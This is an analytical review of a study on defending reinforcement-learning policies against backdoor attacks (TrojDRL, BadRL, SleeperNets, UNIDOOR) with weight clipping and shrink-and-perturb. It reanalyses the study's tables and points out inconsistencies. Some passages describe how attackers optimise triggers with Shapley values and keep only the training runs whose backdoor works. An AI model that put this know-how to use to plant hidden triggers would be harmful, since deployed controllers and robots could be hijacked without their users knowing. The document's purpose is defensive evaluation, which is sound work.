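Most of the classic tasks have few actions, which helps the attacker. A policy that acted at random would match the target action on half of the triggered steps in CartPole, which has two actions, and on a third of them in Acrobot and MountainCar, which have three. It would almost never match in Pendulum, where the action is a continuous torque. Its average match rate over the four tasks is about 0.29, so an attack success rate near that level is little evidence of a working backdoor.

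The table gives the attack success rate on the classic tasks, with the spread that Ma and colleagues print beside each average.

| Attack | No intervention | Clipping | Change | Shrink-and-perturb | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 0.749 ± 0.186 | 0.585 ± 0.287 | −0.164 | 0.731 ± 0.198 | −0.018 |
| BadRL | 0.698 ± 0.196 | 0.464 ± 0.320 | −0.234 | 0.681 ± 0.209 | −0.017 |
| SleeperNets | 0.724 ± 0.188 | 0.715 ± 0.171 | −0.009 | 0.739 ± 0.179 | +0.015 |
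| UNIDOOR | 0.772 ± 0.171 | 0.653 ± 0.209 | −0.119 | 0.753 ± 0.192 | −0.019 |
| Average | 0.736 | 0.604 | −0.132 | 0.726 | −0.010 |

Weight clipping weakened the backdoors only where it also damaged the policy. Benign performance fell to 0.812 under BadRL, which lost the most attack success, to 0.831 under UNIDOOR, and to 0.855 under TrojDRL. Under SleeperNets, it stayed at 0.988, and clipping barely weakened the backdoors.

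Some of the drop in attack success after clipping may occur because the policy has become worse at its task, not because the backdoor is weaker, since several target actions are what a good policy would do anyway. One CartPole trigger makes the pole appear to lean about 24 degrees to the left, and the target action is to push the cart left, which is also how a cart catches a pole falling to the left. One MountainCar trigger sets the car's velocity to its maximum towards the right, and the target action is to accelerate right. The car can climb the hill only by rocking back and forth, so a competent policy usually accelerates in the direction the car is already moving.

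A backdoor of this kind can still do harm when the attacker keeps it active. In their earlier work on UNIDOOR, Ma and colleagues forced a MountainCar policy to accelerate right on every step, and the car never reached the top.

The main results for the classic tasks do not include how often a clean policy takes the target action when the trigger is present. Ma and colleagues measured this rate as 0.000 in two multi-agent games, but those games have continuous actions, which rarely match a target by accident. Without the rate for the classic tasks, readers cannot tell how much of the 0.736 comes from the backdoors, or how much of the fall to 0.604 is a loss of backdoor behaviour.

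Shrink-and-perturb had no clear effect on the classic tasks. The success rate fell slightly for three attacks and rose slightly for one, each time by less than 0.02. The benign score was perfect, but task performance may still have dropped slightly. If the study used CartPole's official target of 475 steps out of a possible 500, a policy could lose 25 steps per episode and still get a perfect score.

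### Physics tasks

The attacks were much weaker on Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker. Random play would produce the target action at a rate of 0.25 in Lunar Lander and almost never in Bipedal Walker, where the target is full speed forwards or backwards on all the motors at once. The average across the two tasks would be about 0.125. Without any intervention, TrojDRL and SleeperNets did only slightly better than that.

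| Attack | No intervention | Clipping | Change | Shrink-and-perturb | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 0.184 ± 0.101 | 0.311 ± 0.024 | +0.127 | 0.211 ± 0.046 | +0.027 |
| BadRL | 0.277 ± 0.271 | 0.292 ± 0.272 | +0.015 | 0.202 ± 0.211 | −0.075 |
| SleeperNets | 0.149 ± 0.143 | 0.062 ± 0.073 | −0.087 | 0.130 ± 0.121 | −0.019 |
| UNIDOOR | 0.326 ± 0.177 | 0.439 ± 0.087 | +0.113 | 0.239 ± 0.168 | −0.087 |
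| Average | 0.234 | 0.276 | +0.042 | 0.195 | −0.039 |

With weight clipping, the attack success rate fell for SleeperNets but rose for the other three attacks. It rose by more than two thirds of its original value for TrojDRL, by about a third for UNIDOOR, and only slightly for BadRL.

Under the three attacks that succeeded more often with clipping, the policy also got worse at its own task, such as walking or landing, which is the worst combination for a user. Benign performance with clipping was 0.832 under TrojDRL, 0.838 under BadRL and 0.824 under UNIDOOR, but 1.000 under SleeperNets. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to a backdoor needing fewer weights than an ordinary control skill.

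The SleeperNets baseline of 0.149 fits the family average, and the weight-decay results also support it. For SleeperNets, the main table gives 0.109 without an intervention and 0.149 ± 0.143 with weight decay. For TrojDRL and BadRL on these tasks, the table's results with weight decay are identical to those without an intervention. The direction of the clipping result is the same with either baseline, but shrink-and-perturb lowers attack success under SleeperNets by 0.019 if measured from 0.149 and raises it by 0.021 if measured from 0.109.

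A higher match rate does not always mean a stronger backdoor, because a damaged policy might get stuck on one action and match some targets by accident. This could explain very little in Lunar Lander, where the four single triggers have four different target actions. A policy stuck on any one of them would score 0.25 on average, whether the attacker uses one trigger or several. Accidental matches could explain more in Bipedal Walker. A walker stuck at full speed forwards on every motor would match one trigger's target every time and the other's never, for a rate of 0.5 with no backdoor. Comparing the rate of target actions with and without the trigger would distinguish a backdoor from a stuck policy, but the published tables give only the rate with the trigger.

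### Comparing the changes with the spread

The ± figures in these tables mostly reflect differences between tasks. They are consistent with a standard deviation over two values per control task, one for single triggers and one for several triggers at once, which makes eight values in the classic family and four in the physics family. For instance, benign performance on the classic tasks under SleeperNets with clipping is 0.988 ± 0.032, which matches the mean and standard deviation of seven values of 1 and one of 0.904.

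A large spread is therefore not evidence that an average is unreliable. The runs with and without clipping used the same triggers on the same tasks, so a task that resists backdoors lowers both averages and widens both spreads. The relevant uncertainty is how much the results vary when the same run is repeated with different random seeds, and three seeds per combination give only a rough estimate of it. Still, the spread is the only measure of variation reported with the averages, and it helps in judging the size of the changes.

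Only one of the 16 changes in the two tables is larger than both of the spreads beside it, and it favours the attacker. TrojDRL's success on the physics tasks rose by 0.127 with clipping, against spreads of 0.101 and 0.024. The fall of 0.234 for BadRL on the classic tasks is larger than the spread without clipping (0.196) but smaller than the spread with it (0.320). None of the shrink-and-perturb changes exceeds either of its spreads.

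The same figures give some idea of which tasks paid for clipping. On the physics tasks, the mean benign performance and its spread add up to almost exactly 1 under each of the three attacks that did damage:

| Attack | Benign performance with clipping | Mean plus spread |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 0.832 ± 0.169 | 1.001 |
| BadRL | 0.838 ± 0.163 | 1.001 |
| UNIDOOR | 0.824 ± 0.176 | 1.000 |

No score can exceed 1, and the simplest pattern that fits these numbers is two values at 1 and two at about 0.66. Most likely, the score stayed at 1 on one of the two simulators and fell by about a third on the other. If the loss was on Lunar Lander and the target score is 200 points, 0.66 corresponds to an average of roughly 73 points per flight, far too low to count as solving the task. The loss could also be uneven between runs. If one run in three failed completely, the average would also fall by a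 third, but the user would face a different kind of risk than if every policy declined mildly.

Clipping did more widespread damage on the classic tasks, where it must have harmed at least two of the four under each of TrojDRL, BadRL and UNIDOOR. Under TrojDRL, a loss confined to one task would have produced a spread of at least 0.25 in benign performance, but the reported spread is 0.149. The figures for BadRL and UNIDOOR rule out a single-task loss in the same way.

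### Five clipping limits

Ma and colleagues repeated the TrojDRL attack on the physics tasks with five limits to check whether a single badly chosen limit had caused the rise.

| Clipping limit | Attack success | Benign performance |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.184 ± 0.101 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| ±0.1 | 0.281 ± 0.066 | 0.909 ± 0.028 |
| ±0.2 | 0.311 ± 0.024 | 0.832 ± 0.169 |
| ±0.3 | 0.238 ± 0.123 | 0.897 ± 0.010 |
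| ±0.4 | 0.249 ± 0.139 | 0.881 ± 0.027 |
| ±0.5 | 0.248 ± 0.138 | 0.892 ± 0.019 |

Clipping reduced benign performance, but no limit in this range made the policy less likely to respond to the trigger.

Some of the rise could be chance. In the same set of tests, the researchers varied the number of steps spectral normalisation uses to estimate how strongly each layer amplifies its input, from one to five. This changes the precision of the estimate and should make little difference to a backdoor, yet attack success ranged from 0.165 to 0.233. That spread of 0.068 gives a rough idea of how much these averages vary by chance. The rises at the three loosest clipping limits, between 0.054 and 0.065, are within it, but the rises of 0.097 at ±0.1 and 0.127 at ±0.2 are larger. An unusually low baseline probably does not explain the pattern, because the spectral normalisation results fall on both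 sides of the baseline value of 0.184.

Benign performance was highest at ±0.1, the tightest limit, and hardly better at ±0.5 than at ±0.4. This is unexpected, because a tighter limit clips more weights and changes them more, so it should do more damage to a trained policy. Either the loss in performance depends on a few very large weights that every one of these limits would clip, or the differences between limits are mostly noise.

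The results for ±0.2 also differ from those at the other four limits, where the spread in benign performance is below 0.03, so both simulators lost roughly a tenth. At ±0.2 the spread is 0.169, with a heavy loss in about half of the results and none in the rest. The main results apparently used ±0.2, which has the highest attack success and the lowest benign performance of the five limits. At ±0.3, clipping would have looked milder in both respects, raising attack success by 0.054 and lowering benign performance by 0.103.

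### Optimised triggers

All the results so far use triggers that the researchers fixed in advance, such as an extreme value for one sensor, but an attacker can choose the trigger more carefully. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TooBadRL*, tested triggers that alter different parts of the state and set different values there. Attack success and benign performance both varied widely, and some triggers failed completely.

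Their own attack chooses the trigger in stages:

1. It lets the policy train normally until a statistical test finds no further improvement in its score.
2. It estimates how much each number in the state contributes to the policy's output, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It picks the most influential number for the trigger.
3. It adjusts the trigger's value, within the range that the simulator allows, to make the target action as likely as possible.

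With PPO, the attack success rate reached 0.9994 on Acrobot, 0.9711 on Pendulum and 0.9796 on Bipedal Walker, and benign performance stayed close to that of a clean policy. The Bipedal Walker rate is far above the 2026 physics average of 0.234. The attack partly resembles post-training injection because it starts only after the policy has stopped improving, although the attacker is present from the start of training.

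Ma and colleagues tested a more limited form of optimisation by restoring the trigger tuning that they had removed from BadRL. They ran BadRL with and without it in post-training injection, and reported these attack success rates for weight clipping:

| Triggers | Classic: no intervention | Classic: "weight clipping" | Physics: no intervention | Physics: "weight clipping" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.698 | 0.681 | 0.277 | 0.202 |
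| Optimised | 0.667 | 0.668 | 0.326 | 0.281 |

On the physics tasks, the reduction is 0.075 with fixed triggers and 0.045 with optimised ones. The researchers conclude that optimising the trigger makes BadRL less susceptible to the interventions, because a better trigger causes less conflict between learning the backdoor and keeping the ordinary skill.

If the main table is right, the clipping figures for fixed triggers are wrong. The main table gives BadRL with clipping an attack success rate of 0.464 on the classic tasks and 0.292 on the physics tasks. The fixed-trigger figures for clipping, 0.681 and 0.202, are the main table's values for shrink-and-perturb. The spreads (0.209 and 0.211) and benign performance (1.000 in both families) also match shrink-and-perturb. The rows for no intervention, spectral normalisation and layer normalisation match the rows of the same name in the main table.

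The labelling error is probably in the trigger test rather than the main table. Only weight clipping has a limit to vary, so the test of five limits must have used it, and its results at ±0.2 match the clipping figures in the main table. The paper's conference page has no corrected figures.

If the row describes shrink-and-perturb, the study does not test clipping against optimised triggers, and the fall of 0.075 that the researchers attribute to clipping would have a different cause. In the main table, clipping raised BadRL's success on the physics tasks by 0.015, so there was no reduction for a better trigger to make smaller.

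The finding is weak even when limited to shrink-and-perturb. It rests on a difference of 0.030 between two reductions, with spreads of up to 0.462 around the averages. Optimisation did not improve the attack on the classic tasks, where attack success without an intervention fell from 0.698 to 0.667.

### Backdoors that work almost every time

The spread of 0.462 is informative in another way. A rate can lie only between 0 and 1, and for values with mean m the largest possible standard deviation is

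$$\sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

For results between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.326, the largest possible standard deviation is 0.469. BadRL with optimised triggers came very close to that maximum on the physics tasks, so nearly all of its results must have been near 0 or near 1. The figures are consistent with a third of the results being about 0.98 and the rest zero. With the intervention labelled "weight clipping", they are consistent with a third being about 0.84 and the rest zero. The weight-clipping average of 0.281 would then describe hardly any of the policies, since most would have no working backdoor and the others would have responded to the trigger on more than four steps out of five.

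The earlier experiments on UNIDOOR point the same way. Ma and colleagues reported post-training results task by task, without any intervention:

| Task | Attack success, one trigger | Attack success, several triggers |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Acrobot | 0.756 | 0.802 |
| MountainCar | 0.808 | 0.749 |
| Pendulum | 0.866 | 0.817 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.711 | 0.426 |
| Bipedal Walker | 0.333 | 0.333 |

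With each task weighted equally, these results average 0.849 for the classic family and 0.451 for the physics family. The 2026 study found lower rates for the same attack, 0.772 and 0.326. One likely reason is that it allowed the attacker to alter at most one transition in 250, while the earlier paper altered one in every 16 to 64 in a sensitivity test. These gaps of 0.077 and 0.125 are about as large as the changes that clipping made to UNIDOOR's success, so the amount of data the attacker can alter may matter as much as whether clipping is on.

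The result for Bipedal Walker with one trigger is almost certainly a mixture of complete successes and complete failures. The evidence is the paper's harmonic mean of attack success and benign performance, which the researchers calculated for each case before averaging. Benign performance was 1.000, so a case with attack success a has a harmonic mean of

$$\frac{2a}{1+a}$$

The reported harmonic mean is 0.333, the same as the average attack success rate. If every run had an attack success rate of 0.333, the harmonic mean would be 0.5. The harmonic mean is higher than the attack success rate whenever that rate is strictly between 0 and 1, so the two averages can match only if each run's rate was close to 0 or 1. The results of the six runs (two triggers with three seeds each) are consistent with two backdoors that worked every time and four that never worked.

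With two triggers in the same walker policy, attack success was again 0.333, but the harmonic mean was 0.444. This fits the policy learning one trigger in two runs and neither in the third. Lunar Lander with one trigger looks similar to the first case. Its reported harmonic mean is 0.714, whereas a uniform success rate of 0.711 would have given 0.819, so some of the triggers must have worked nearly always and others hardly at all.

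A successful backdoor can ruin task performance. In CartPole, where nearly every attempt succeeded, the policy normally kept the pole up for about 495 steps, but for only about 10 when the backdoor was held active.

An attacker who repackages a policy can test each attempt, discard the failures and release the one that works. If a third of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, three attempts give a 70 per cent chance of at least one working backdoor, and five give 87 per cent. An intervention that lowers the average by making some attempts fail would mainly make such an attacker do more training runs. To protect the user, it would also have to weaken the best attempt, and the family averages for clipping and shrink-and-perturb do not show whether either method did.

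## Results on simulated robots

The three robots had the lowest attack success rates in post-training injection and the largest apparent losses in benign task performance. The average attack success rate was 0.178 with no intervention, 0.096 with weight clipping and 0.108 with shrink-and-perturb. Benign task performance was 0.745, 0.544 and 0.516 respectively. Shrink-and-perturb therefore appears to reduce performance slightly more than clipping here, although it caused no measurable loss on the other six tasks. However, two tables in the paper give different figures for the robots' performance without an intervention, and both losses are much smaller if one of those figures is used.

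### Results by attack

The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page describes a robot in the MuJoCo simulator with a torso, thigh, leg and foot. The policy has to make it hop forwards by applying torque at three hinges. Ma and colleagues used a similar robot in another simulator, PyBullet. Reacher has two joints, and Half Cheetah has six.

On each robot, one trigger is meant to make the policy apply a torque of 1 to every joint, and another a torque of −1. The attacker implants the first trigger, the second, or both. With three seeds for each case, there are nine runs per robot for each combination of attack and intervention. The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over the three robots.

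| Attack | No intervention | Clipping | Shrink-and-perturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 0.344 ± 0.311 | 0.344 ± 0.356 | 0.422 ± 0.317 |
| BadRL | 0.005 ± 0.006 | 0.002 ± 0.003 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |
| SleeperNets | 0.099 ± 0.102 | 0.002 ± 0.003 | 0.001 ± 0.001 |
| UNIDOOR | 0.264 ± 0.210 | 0.034 ± 0.048 | 0.009 ± 0.017 |
| Average | 0.178 | 0.096 | 0.108 |

Nearly all of the average reduction comes from SleeperNets and UNIDOOR. BadRL had no working backdoor to remove. Clipping left TrojDRL's success at 0.344, and it rose to 0.422 with shrink-and-perturb.

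The UNIDOOR result is shrink-and-perturb's best against any attack in any family. Without an intervention, UNIDOOR's success rate was 0.433 on Reacher and 0.354 on Hopper. Ma and colleagues do not report results for each robot with clipping or shrink-and-perturb, but no robot's rate can be more than three times the average over all three. UNIDOOR's success rate on any one robot was therefore at most about 0.10 with clipping and 0.03 with shrink-and-perturb.

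Averages this low also limit what an attacker could gain by keeping only the best run. Even if one run had produced all of UNIDOOR's remaining success with shrink-and-perturb, its backdoor would have worked on only about a quarter of triggered steps. With clipping, the average of 0.034 is high enough that the backdoor could have worked most of the time in one run.

### Why most attacks failed without an intervention

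The robots are a hard target partly because of how the study counts success. In the *UNIDOOR* paper, Ma and colleagues measure the distance to the target over all joints together, as ordinary Euclidean distance. If each of n joints misses its target by the same amount e, the action counts as a match only if

$$e\sqrt{n}\le 0.05$$

Each joint can therefore miss by 0.035 on Reacher, 0.029 on Hopper and 0.020 on Half Cheetah, where torques run from −1 to 1. A Half Cheetah policy that responded to the trigger with a torque of 0.95 on every joint would score 0, the same as one that did not respond at all. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* uses a looser limit of 0.2 per joint. Some of the failed attacks might count as successes by that standard, and a near miss could still make a robot fall.

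A looser tolerance would not necessarily make the attack itself easier, because in UNIDOOR the tolerance also determines which actions earn the attacker's reward during training. When Ma and colleagues loosened it slightly in earlier tests on non-robot tasks, the attack did not consistently improve. They suggest that a looser tolerance makes the link between trigger and action less clear.

The size of the reward matters even more on these robots. In the earlier tests, where the attacker was present from the start of training, UNIDOOR had an average success rate of 0.888 on the three robots, but only 0.011 without the part that adjusts the reward. BadRL probably failed almost completely because it uses the smallest positive reward that the task offers, which can be close to zero in a robot task with finely graded rewards.

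Larger rewards for the target action made backdoor attacks on Hopper succeed but reduced benign performance. With a single trigger implanted from scratch, BadRL had a success rate of 0.110 and benign performance of 0.980. TrojDRL's reward of 1 gave a success rate of 0.995 and benign performance of 0.442. An attack that added 10 points for the target action had about the same success rate, 0.994, but benign performance fell to 0.218.

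Although BadRL had a low success rate in PyBullet, it produced the target behaviour in 57.0 per cent of the TurtleBot3 trials in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, against 34.5 per cent for TrojDRL. Those robots navigated with several kinds of sensor, and the attacker used a printed patch as the trigger, so the PyBullet result is weak evidence of how BadRL performs on real machines.

Reward size cannot be the whole explanation, because attacks that worked well on untrained robot policies did much worse on trained ones. In the 2026 study, TrojDRL's success rate was 0.974 with from-scratch injection and 0.344 with post-training injection. UNIDOOR's rates were 0.888 and 0.264, respectively.

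### Damage without an intervention

The robots were the only family in which benign performance fell below 1.000 in post-training injection with no intervention. Ma and colleagues give these results robot by robot:

| Attack | Hopper: attack success | Hopper: benign | Reacher: attack success | Reacher: benign | Half Cheetah: attack success | Half Cheetah: benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 0.785 | 0.023 | 0.034 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.340 |
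| BadRL | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.423 |
| SleeperNets | 0.002 | 0.538 | 0.211 | 0.867 | 0.084 | 0.715 |
| UNIDOOR | 0.354 | 0.384 | 0.433 | 0.935 | 0.004 | 0.831 |

Benign performance was worst on Hopper, where it averaged 0.247 over the four attacks, compared with 0.951 on Reacher and 0.577 on Half Cheetah. Policies trained without an attacker averaged 0.989 over the nine tasks, so no single task can have averaged below about 0.90. If the finished Hopper policies were that good before the attack, they lost most of their performance during it.

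TrojDRL's high success rate on Hopper is less of a threat than it looks, because the policy's benign performance was 0.023, barely better than random, and anyone who watched the robot move would reject it. The policy did still respond to the triggers. A policy that always applied the same torque would score at most 0.5 when both triggers are in use, and the reported spread on Hopper is only 0.021, which suggests that the success rate with both triggers was also well above 0.5. UNIDOOR on Reacher is more worrying, because the backdoor worked on 43 per cent of triggered steps and the arm still performed almost normally.

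In the table, BadRL created practically no backdoor on Hopper, yet benign performance was only 0.042. The same attack had left Hopper's score close to perfect in the earlier from-scratch tests, so the further training itself may have caused the damage. Elsayed and colleagues found that long training alone can cause such a loss in PPO, and the 2026 study has no clean run to rule this out.

The way training resumed may also have contributed. The robot tasks are the only ones in the study with reward normalisation, which rescales rewards using statistics gathered during training. If those statistics were reset when the attacker resumed training, the first updates could have made a good policy worse. The paper does not report whether they were reset.

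Unlike the other policies, the robot policies were already losing performance without any intervention, which may help explain why shrink-and-perturb appears to reduce task performance only on the robots. Shrinking the weights also changes a torque more directly than it changes a choice between discrete actions. This alone does not explain the difference, because Pendulum and Bipedal Walker have continuous actions too, and both kept a perfect score with shrink-and-perturb.

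### Two baselines for the cost

The disagreement between the paper's two tables affects only TrojDRL and BadRL. For SleeperNets and UNIDOOR, the robot-by-robot results average to the main table's figures. For TrojDRL, the benign average is

$$\frac{0.023+1.000+0.340}{3}=0.454$$

while the main table gives 0.722. The next table compares both baselines with the results under each intervention.

| Attack | Benign, no intervention: main table | Benign, no intervention: from robot-by-robot results | Benign, clipping | Benign, shrink-and-perturb |
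|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.510 | 0.462 |
| BadRL | 0.833 | 0.488 | 0.577 | 0.547 |
| SleeperNets | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.566 | 0.580 |
| UNIDOOR | 0.716 | 0.717 | 0.522 | 0.474 |
| Average | 0.745 | 0.592 | 0.544 | 0.516 |

Compared with the main table's baseline, clipping lowered benign performance by 0.201 and shrink-and-perturb lowered it by 0.229. Compared with the baseline calculated from the individual robots, the drops are 0.048 and 0.076. Recalculating the baseline changes the attack success rate less. The average without an intervention is 0.159 instead of 0.178, so the reduction from clipping shrinks from 0.082 to 0.064, and the reduction from shrink-and-perturb from 0.070 to 0.051.

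For TrojDRL and BadRL, whether the interventions lowered or raised benign performance depends on the baseline used. With the main table's figures, clipping and shrink-and-perturb both lowered it by between 0.21 and 0.29. With the recalculated figures, clipping raised it by 0.056 under TrojDRL and 0.089 under BadRL, and shrink-and-perturb raised it by 0.008 and 0.059, respectively. Against TrojDRL's recalculated attack success baseline of 0.273, attack success rose with clipping instead of staying the same, and rose by 0.149 instead of 0.078 with shrink-and-perturb.

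The BadRL baseline matters most because its runs are the closest in the study to clean further training of a robot policy. The runs still contain altered transitions, but almost no backdoor formed. If benign performance without an intervention was 0.833, both methods badly damaged policies that had no working backdoor. If it was 0.488, the policies deteriorated even without the methods, and both methods slightly reduced the loss.

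The main table and the robot-by-robot table seem to draw on different sets of runs for TrojDRL and BadRL. The spreads differ as well as the averages, so a misprinted digit probably does not explain the disagreement. Benign spreads calculated from the robot-by-robot results are about 0.41 for TrojDRL and 0.39 for BadRL, but the main table has 0.280 and 0.217. The same calculation reproduces the main table's spreads for SleeperNets (0.164) and UNIDOOR (0.258).

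As in the other families, the large ± figures probably reflect differences between tasks more than between runs. With clipping, benign performance had a spread of 0.38 to 0.41 under every attack. For example, scores of 1.00, 0.69 and 0.04 on the three robots have an average of 0.577 and a standard deviation of 0.40, close to the result for BadRL with clipping. An owner of one of these robots would usually see almost no loss or an almost complete one, rather than the average.

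### Weight decay as a check

The weight decay results help in judging which baseline is more plausible. Ma and colleagues set weight decay's strength to 0.00001, which was so weak that two of the attacks gave identical results with and without it on the physics tasks. On the robots, average benign performance with weight decay was 0.611, close to the recalculated baseline of 0.592 and well below the main table's 0.745.

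The results for the other interventions also suggest that the main table's baseline is too high for two of the attacks. Apart from SAM, all six, including weight decay, had averages between 0.516 and 0.611. If the main table is right, six quite different techniques each lowered the robots' performance by at least 0.13. A baseline error would explain much of this more simply, so the smaller losses, 0.048 for clipping and 0.076 for shrink-and-perturb, are more likely. The evidence is not conclusive, because results for individual attacks vary a lot. Compared with the recalculated baseline, weight decay's benign performance was 0.19 higher under BadRL and 0.13 lower under SleeperNets.

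The comparison also weakens the most encouraging results for the defender. The two tables agree on the baselines for SleeperNets and UNIDOOR, but weight decay alone reduced SleeperNets' success rate from 0.099 to 0.006 and UNIDOOR's from 0.264 to 0.090. Either these backdoors are so fragile that almost any change to training prevents them, or the runs without an intervention happened to favour the attacker. Clipping and shrink-and-perturb hardly improved on weight decay for SleeperNets, but they reduced UNIDOOR's success rate further, to 0.034 and 0.009 respectively, so part of their effect is probably real.

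Under UNIDOOR, that further reduction came with a further loss of benign performance, from 0.603 with weight decay to 0.522 with clipping and 0.474 with shrink-and-perturb. Under SleeperNets, where little of the backdoor was left for either method to remove, the three scores were almost the same: 0.579, 0.566 and 0.580.

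## Why clipping affects trained policies more than untrained ones

Clipping lowered the average attack success rate by only about 5 per cent when the attacker was present from the start of training (from-scratch injection), compared with 17.5 per cent in post-training injection. Benign performance rose slightly in from-scratch injection, whereas it fell in post-training injection. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger weights of a finished policy and to competition between the backdoor and the ordinary task. Some of their evidence fits this explanation, but the explanation does not show why clipping made backdoors more successful on the physics tasks.

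### Results of from-scratch injection

The table gives the from-scratch results. The last row counts each of the nine control tasks equally.

| Family | Attack success: none | Clipping | Shrink-and-perturb | Benign performance: none | Clipping | Shrink-and-perturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | 0.698 | 0.682 | 0.696 | 0.971 | 0.967 | 0.981 |
| Physics control | 0.608 | 0.587 | 0.576 | 0.965 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
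| Simulated robots | 0.595 | 0.536 | 0.479 | 0.867 | 0.899 | 0.834 |
| All nine tasks | 0.644 | 0.612 | 0.597 | 0.935 | 0.948 | 0.934 |

On the classic tasks, clipping lowered attack success for TrojDRL and BadRL and raised it slightly for SleeperNets and UNIDOOR. On the physics tasks, it lowered attack success a little for all four attacks.

The physics baseline is uncertain. Another table in the paper gives it as 0.568, because it lists the SleeperNets success rate as 0.460 instead of 0.620. If that lower baseline is correct, both methods raised attack success. The higher baseline is more likely, since the SleeperNets result with weight decay is also 0.620.

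Unlike clipping, shrink-and-perturb lowered attack success slightly more in from-scratch injection (by 0.047) than in post-training injection (by 0.036), although Ma and colleagues conclude that interventions matter more after training. Most of the from-scratch reduction comes from the robot runs, where the very weak weight decay also lowered attack success, from 0.595 to 0.502. Attack success in the robot runs without an intervention may have been high by chance.

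Weight decay was so weak in this study that it can serve as a second baseline. The next table gives the average change over the nine tasks relative to each baseline.

| Method and measure | From scratch, against none | Post-training, against none | From scratch, against weight decay | Post-training, against weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, attack success | −0.031 | −0.077 | +0.001 | −0.068 |
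| Clipping, benign performance | +0.013 | −0.153 | +0.016 | −0.108 |
| Shrink-and-perturb, attack success | −0.047 | −0.036 | −0.014 | −0.028 |
| Shrink-and-perturb, benign performance | −0.001 | −0.076 | +0.001 | −0.032 |

Clipping affects trained policies more than untrained ones whichever baseline is used. Compared with weight decay, clipping has practically no effect on attack success when the backdoor is injected during training from scratch. The effects of shrink-and-perturb are too small to tell from the data whether the stage of injection matters.

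Clipping and the attack together also show no sign of harming a policy that starts from random weights. Clipping lowered benign performance by 0.007 in clean training and raised it by 0.013 under attack. The part of the loss that depends on the attack is therefore −0.013 − 0.007 = −0.020, a slight gain.

### The proposed explanation

Ma and colleagues use "activation pathway" for a set of connected weights that together perform one function. Their explanation runs as follows:

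1. The backdoor's pathway rests on a small number of large weights, while the ordinary task relies on a great many weights working together.
2. Clipping reduces every weight beyond the limit, which damages both pathways.
3. Further training rebuilds both at once, in the same network, and the two compete. This makes training less stable.
4. In a new policy the weights are still small, so clipping changes few of them, and the network can quickly rebuild whatever it loses.
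5. In a finished policy the weights are larger, so clipping changes more of them. The network also has less freedom to rebuild, and the attacker has to force the backdoor into weights that already serve the task.
6. The backdoor needs few weights and recovers quickly even under the limit. The ordinary skill needs many and recovers less well, so benign performance falls further than attack success.

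Shrink-and-perturb, in this account, damages the backdoor's pathway more gently, causes less competition, and so has a weaker effect.

The earlier *UNIDOOR* paper supports the idea that a backdoor is easier to learn than a control task. It argues that a trigger maps to one fixed action, which requires no planning or trade-offs between actions, and that triggered states make up a tiny part of all possible states. UNIDOOR therefore delays the start of its attack so that the backdoor does not dominate training. Its default settings are based on the policy learning the backdoor by halfway through training and the ordinary task by three quarters of the way through. The delay and the default settings are design choices, not measurements of how many weights each task needs.

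In step 1 of the explanation, the small number of backdoor weights is a weakness, but in step 6 it is an advantage. Both can be true, because a function that depends on a few weights is easy to break and may also be quick to repair. The attack success rate would then fall if the damage lasts and stay the same if the repair is fast, so the explanation fits either result unless someone measures how quickly each pathway recovers.

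### The first cut comes before the backdoor

The account does not quite fit the order of events in post-training injection. When clipping first acts on a finished policy, the attacker has barely started, so there is hardly any backdoor to cut. Nearly all the large weights then come from learning the ordinary task. After that, clipping keeps the backdoor from acquiring large weights rather than cutting ones it already has.

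The first clip can change a trained policy's weights far more than later clips do. Clipping to ±0.2 reduces a weight of 0.9 by 0.7. After that, one update with the Adam optimiser rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate, which was 0.0003 in the PPO runs of Elsayed and colleagues. The weight can therefore exceed the limit by only about 0.0003 before the next clip removes the excess.

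This suggests a simpler explanation, that clipping hardly affects new policies because they haven't yet learned anything it could destroy. Ma and colleagues say that clipping changes few weights when a backdoor is injected during training from scratch, but about a quarter of the initial hidden-layer weights lie beyond ±0.2. Those weights are random, and the policy then learns both the ordinary task and the backdoor within the limit.

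The shock alone cannot explain the effect, however. On the classic and physics tasks, trained policies with clipping kept almost all their benign performance under SleeperNets but lost 15 to 19 per cent under the other attacks. If those runs started from the same or similar policies, the first clipping was about equally severe in all of them, so the attack must have influenced how well the policy recovered. This is the best evidence in the study for some form of competition, although competition does not explain why SleeperNets should compete less than the other attacks.

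The claim that a finished policy has less freedom to rebuild is harder to assess. The first clip leaves no large weights, so the lack of freedom would have to come from the clipping limit itself or from some effect of long training that clipping does not reverse.

Attacking a policy that had learned its task under the weight limit could separate the two explanations, because there would be no shock from newly imposed clipping. If benign performance still fell, competition under the limit would be the more likely cause.

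### Evidence from inside the networks

Ma and colleagues mapped the size of each weight in the second layer of a policy network after ordinary training, after a backdoor attack, and after an attack with clipping. In the attacked network without clipping, a few weights were much larger than in the clean one. Ma and colleagues infer that the backdoor depends on these weights.

The map shows that the large weights appeared together with the backdoor, but this does not prove that they carry it. The attacker gives unusually large rewards in rare states, which could enlarge weights that have little to do with recognising the trigger. A direct test would reduce only the highlighted weights and then measure attack success and benign performance. The map also covers only one layer. A second visualisation compares the two stages and shows substantially larger weights in post-training injection. This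 supports the explanation's claim about weight size, but not its claim about competition.

The researchers also ranked the eight settings by weight size, from 1 (smallest) to 8, measuring size as the root mean square of all the weights in the linear layers. Clipping had an average rank of 1.28 and shrink-and-perturb 3.70. Clipping was the only intervention with a lower average rank than no intervention.

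That first place is close to inevitable, because if no weight can exceed 0.2, the root mean square cannot exceed 0.2 either, whether or not there is a backdoor. The ranks also don't show how large the differences are. Weight decay was nearly inactive, but its average rank was 6.02, worse than no intervention, probably because of differences too small to matter.

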